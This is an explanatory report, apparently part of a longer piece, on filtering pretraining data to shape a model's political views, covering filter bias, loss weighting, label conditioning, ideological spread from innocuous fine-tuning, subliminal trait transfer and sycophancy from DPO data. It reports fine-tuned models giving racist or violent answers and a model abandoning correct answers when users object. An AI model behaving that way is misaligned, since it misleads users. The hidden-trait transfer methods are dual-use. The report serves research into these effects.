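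*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used language models playing different personas to label text on 15 political topics in C4, a large web corpus used to train several well-known models. The corpus leaned left on social questions such as abortion and gender equality, but was fairly balanced on economic ones. If that balance extends to the minimum wage, a filter would start from a corpus without a strong lean on that topic.

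You et al. compared the corpus's lean with models' answers, and also fine-tuned models, to test whether the lean carries over. They concluded that political bias in web text can spread to what models write. The fine-tuning makes this stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because the researchers changed what a model learned. But the fine-tuning added text rather than removing it, as did the experiments with one-sided posts and articles.

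### What else a filter removes

Filters designed to make a corpus safer often remove more text about some people than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on samples of web pages, with about 128,000 people mentioned in each sample. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they came from Western or formerly colonised countries, and put minorities such as African Americans in the second group. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed.

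| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the hate speech classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. One reason is that the list contains many sexual terms, and pornographic acting was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. The two quality filters removed mentions of men more often. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The stricter one deleted 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

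The harm filters changed the overall balance only slightly. The word list would reduce women's share of mentions of Western people from 20.6% to 20.3%. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so they didn't measure whether a difference this size affects what a model writes.

Filters with the same purpose can also delete different text. A profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the hate speech classifier flagged. Two NLI models with similar accuracy might likewise remove different passages about the minimum wage. If restaurant and farm employers often appear as opponents of an increase, one model might delete more text about restaurants and the other more text about farm workers. A developer could check for this by comparing how often each trade, region or group appears before and after filtering.

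In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, one human annotator objected that deleting a sentence would lose "some political points of view". Annotators also wanted to keep 76 sentences because they gave practical information, including advice for people with a medical condition. A contradiction filter, unlike the filters in that audit, is meant to remove a political view, but losing practical information along with it would still matter. For example, an article that opposes a higher minimum wage may also be the only one in the corpus that explains how a small business calculates overtime.

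### Giving opposing text less weight

A developer could keep every passage but let the opposing ones count for less. During training, a model's parameters change to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each passage. If Lᵢ is the loss on passage i and cᵢ is that passage's contradiction score, the developer could train on

weighted loss = the sum of (1 − cᵢ) × Lᵢ over all passages

A passage with a score of 0.72 would then count for 28% of its normal weight. The balanced article from earlier, with a score of 0.47, would count for 53%, whereas a filter would either keep or delete all of it. Scoring mistakes would do less harm, but opposing passages would also keep some influence. Calibration would matter more than it does for a filter, because every difference in score would change a passage's weight in training.

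Little evidence supports reshaping a corpus by its values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose continued pretraining on curated text as the last of four ways to change a model's values, after prompts, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning. They applied this sequence to ten values in each of two small models. Only one of the 20 cases, the importance Qwen2.5 7B gives to tradition, was resistant enough to the first three methods to need continued pretraining.

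Zhang and colleagues then tested prompts, reasoning and fine-tuning again on a second dataset. These methods failed again for tradition, which the researchers count as a correct prediction. But the results cover only these methods, so they don't show that curated text would succeed, or how deleting text compares with giving it less weight.

### Labelling text instead of deleting it

Another option is to label each passage during training and use the labels to control the model later. Aharoni and colleagues did this with a single tag for summaries that had passed their NLI filter. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, used much more detailed labels during pretraining. They divided documents into short segments and labelled each one with features from a set of 844, derived from patterns of activity inside another language model. Their main model, with about three billion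 parameters, receives these labels through a separate channel and learns to use them to predict the text.

An ordinary model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. If x is the next word, t the text so far and f a possible label, then

P(x given t) = the sum of P(x given t and f) × P(f given t) over all labels

Suppose a model continues a text with an argument against a higher minimum wage 90% of the time when the label is "opposes" and 10% of the time when it is "supports". If the user's prompt makes "opposes" 70% likely, the model will argue against the increase 66% of the time (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%). If the developer sets the label to "supports", the figure is 10%, whatever the prompt suggests. The model was still trained on arguments against the increase, so it can explain them when a user asks.

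Castillo and colleagues tested whether they could make the model write about chosen concepts, and whether an attacker could stop it by adding text to the prompt. After one automated attack, the model kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Qwen2.5 3B, which received the concept as an ordinary instruction, kept 26%. A model that the researchers had specially trained to follow such instructions kept 85%, so developers may be able to get much of this resistance without changing pretraining.

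Castillo and colleagues estimate that producing the detailed labels for enough text to train a model without repetition would take about half as much computing as the pretraining itself. Their model also did slightly worse on general knowledge questions than a similar model without labels (35.0% against 38.6%), which they attribute to repeating the same training text nearly ten times. Labelling text with an NLI model for a single target statement should take far less computing, since the developer would need only one score per passage instead of 844 features. The researchers didn't test political opinions or compare labelling with filtering, so it is unclear whether a "supports" label would change a model's answers about wages more than deleting the opposing text would.

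## Experiments in which text without open disagreement changed a model's views

A contradiction filter keeps every passage it labels neutral, including almost all text on other subjects. Some of this text may still shift a model's political answers. Chen and colleagues found that slant spread from one topic to others, but their training text was openly political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found a similar spread after training on dry answers about economics, and even on recommendations of country music. They call this ideological generalisation and suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give such answers, then answers other questions as that person would.

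### Answers about economics and music

Graham and colleagues had Claude write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical economics questions. They told Claude not to mention political parties or politicians or use moral language, and they reviewed every answer. On the question of what governments should tax, Claude argued for taxing consumption in the right-leaning answer and warned that taxes on capital do a lot of economic damage. It argued for taxing capital and wealth in the left-leaning answer, and weighed efficiency against fairness in the balanced one. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

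The researchers also made two sets of answers to 100 questions about musical taste, without mentioning parties or policies in either. One set expresses a preference for country music, which they expected a model to associate with American conservatives, and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop.

### How far the shift spread

Another copy of GPT-4.1 judged the answers, from 0 for strongly right-leaning to 1 for strongly left-leaning. For each test question, the researchers calculated

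shift = average score of the fine-tuned model's answers − average score of the original model's answers

If the original model's answers to a question about prisons average 0.65 and the fine-tuned model's average 0.33, the shift is −0.32, a move to the right. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. The table gives the shifts for the three economics models on some of the subjects tested.

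| Subject of the test questions | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of ten social and political subjects | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
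| Hobbies and games (control) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

All three models shifted significantly on all ten social and political subjects. The pattern was almost the same with judges from three other model families, and in a test with no judge, in which the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, the right-trained model 42% and the left-trained model 86%.

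The music answers had effects of about the same size. Over the same ten subjects, the average shift was −0.22 for the model trained to prefer country music and +0.15 for the one trained on the other set. On the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, the country model moved from −8.38 (left) to 3.38 (right), although its fine-tuning data contained nothing about economics.

Training on the balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so not all of the right-trained model's shift came from right-leaning content. The right-trained model's average shift was −0.20 relative to the original GPT-4.1, but −0.15 relative to the balanced model. The left-trained model's shift relative to the balanced model was +0.25. On the Political Compass Test, the balanced model ended up slightly further right on economics than the right-trained one (−3.50 against −4.00). GPT-4.1 started far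 to the left on that test, and training on any academic economics may have moved it towards the centre. The music experiment had no balanced set, so its results may include a similar effect.

Some of the fine-tuned models also gave extreme answers to leading questions, including racist claims and defences of political violence. On 85 prompts meant to draw out far-right views, the original model's answers scored 0.14 on a scale where 1 is fully extreme. The right-trained economics model scored 0.40 and the country model 0.64. The balanced economics model scored 0.29, so more than half of the right-trained economics model's increase also appeared without the right-leaning content.

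### Fine-tuning compared with examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues also used few-shot prompting on the original GPT-4.1, giving it five of the training answers in its prompt and an instruction to keep the same perspective and values on every topic. They define amplification as the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the prompted model's shift.

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. With right-leaning examples, prompting shifted the model by −0.21 and fine-tuning by −0.26. On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt shifted the model by about +0.15, compared with +0.20 from fine-tuning, but right-leaning examples shifted it by only −0.01, compared with −0.20. On criminal justice, prompting with right-leaning examples moved the model left, while fine-tuning on them moved it right.

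The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview which direction fine-tuning will shift a model. It would have predicted the left-leaning economics answers but shown almost no sign of the right-leaning ones. A developer therefore can't rely on a few passages in a prompt to check a filtered dataset for hidden slant.

### What a filter would do with a country-music recommendation

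Suppose the target statement is "Taxes on high incomes should be raised", and a passage in the corpus recommends playing Johnny Cash and Willie Nelson to children. A reader can accept the recommendation and hold any view about taxes, so the correct label is neutral. An NLI model might give the pair raw outputs of −2 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, which makes the contradiction score 0.01. The filter keeps the passage at any sensible threshold. A better NLI model would still keep it, because it would assign neutral an even higher probability.

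Graham and colleagues didn't run an NLI filter on their data, so this is an inference from how such filters work. The nearest evidence comes from six language models that rated the music answers without seeing the researchers' labels. They often scored an answer as neutral, but their other scores matched the labels 91% of the time. A large model could therefore find some of this text if a developer asked it which side the writer was probably on. Filtering out that text would mean deleting harmless writing about country music to prevent a possible shift in a model's views on taxes.

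The economics answers are a less clear case. The right-leaning answer about what to tax argues against taxing capital, so a filter might well drop it if the target statement were about taxes on capital. The filter would keep the same answer if the target statement were about the minimum wage, because the answer is neutral toward that statement.

### A second model, mixed data and human-written text

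The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. Training on right-leaning economics answers shifted it by −0.04 on average (negative is rightward), and training on left-leaning answers shifted it by +0.09. Balanced answers shifted it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did. When the models had to choose between two options, their order was as expected. The original model chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time, the model trained on balanced answers 32%, and the model trained on right-leaning answers 21%.

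Adding unrelated text weakened the effect. Graham and colleagues mixed each set of 200 economics answers with 200 answers to everyday and programming questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 again. The left-trained model's average shift fell from +0.20 to +0.10 but remained significant on all ten subjects. The right-trained model's average shift fell from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant on only two, environment and science. The researchers think the right-leaning answers lost more of their effect because GPT-4.1 already leaned left.

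Language models had written all of this training text, so Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers published by think tanks. They took 147 from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress. The first set shifted GPT-4.1 by −0.07 on average and the second by +0.11. These results are weaker evidence of a broad shift, because the text was openly political and some of the left-leaning set covered subjects in the test.

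The think-tank sets still illustrate a problem with filtering on a single target statement. The right-leaning set is about taxes and economic policy, so most of it is probably neutral towards "The minimum wage should be raised". A filter using that statement would keep those passages, which could move the model to the right.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs never mention it. In the usual experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed to the student only when both models came from the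 same base model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found that traits can also pass between unrelated models, but much more weakly (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control model did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting parameters and the order of their training text, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

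Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, and that it usually disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Tang and colleagues found it with all parameters trained, though in a much smaller model. It is also unclear whether a teacher could pass on a political opinion this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when the teacher loves owls, the student may learn to think of owls without learning to like them.

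An NLI filter can't detect this, because a list of numbers is neutral towards every statement. The practical precaution is to avoid training on text written by a related model with an unwanted slant. Graham and colleagues took this precaution by having Claude write the answers for GPT-4.1, so this kind of transfer is unlikely to explain their results.

### Two consequences for a viewpoint filter

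A filter may leave behind some of the slant it targets. If a developer takes a fine-tuning set from a conservative website and removes the posts opposing higher taxes, the remaining posts about music, business or the environment could still push the model to the right. The trained model might argue against higher taxes even though the filtered data contains no arguments against them.

Training on a filtered dataset may also change opinions that nobody targeted. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this happens because some neurons, which it calls general political neurons, influence the model's stance on every topic. It proposes freezing them during fine-tuning so that a change on one topic doesn't spread to the rest.

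Training less may not solve the problem. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. The more strongly a model learned the behaviour on the first subject, the more it spread to the others. Changing common settings, such as the length of training, mostly strengthened or weakened the behaviour and its spread together. Training only the last few layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery. The researchers didn't test political opinions, but a developer who wants a strong lean on wages and none on immigration could face the same difficulty.

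The direction of an unintended shift can be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry fine-tuned one copy of an open model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models changed their answers to nine political questions, but in similar ways and without a clear lean to either side. They may have learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. Their explanations were often confused, so some of the change may be noise.

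Ordinary training data can have political effects too. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on eight datasets for tasks such as summarisation and question answering significantly changed models' scores on political tests. In a filter study, the random-deletion baseline would help separate such side effects from the filter's effect.

### Small datasets and large corpora

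These fine-tuning sets are small and concentrated, so the results may not carry over to a large web corpus. In Graham and colleagues' main experiments, every answer in a set leaned the same way, and the model trained on the whole set four times. A large web corpus contains praise for both country and hip-hop, so their effects may largely cancel out. The mixing experiment partly supports this objection, since adding an equal amount of unrelated text removed half of one shift and most of the other. In a web corpus, unrelated text would outweigh any such set by far more.

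Filtering a large corpus should also cause less trouble because the neutral text that the filter keeps was there before filtering, so it can't by itself make the filtered model differ from the unfiltered one. It can only limit how far the filter moves the model. Opinions on other subjects would change mainly if the filter removed text unevenly, for example by deleting long conservative articles because one paragraph opposed a higher minimum wage.

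Large datasets can also have this effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied about 260,000 preference examples used to train OLMo 3, an open model. After training on these examples with direct preference optimization (DPO), the model abandoned correct answers 32% of the time when a user objected, up from 12%, although the researchers found no example that openly showed this behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples made little difference, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

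That dataset had an unusual pattern. In about half of the examples, a large model that often gave in to users had written every preferred answer, and a small model that rarely did so had written every rejected one. Training only on the part with answers from 23 different models had less than half the effect of training on the full dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which is closer to training on filtered text, also had less than half the effect. A web corpus has far more than 23 authors, so it is less likely to have a consistent hidden slant than a fine-tuning set written by a single model.
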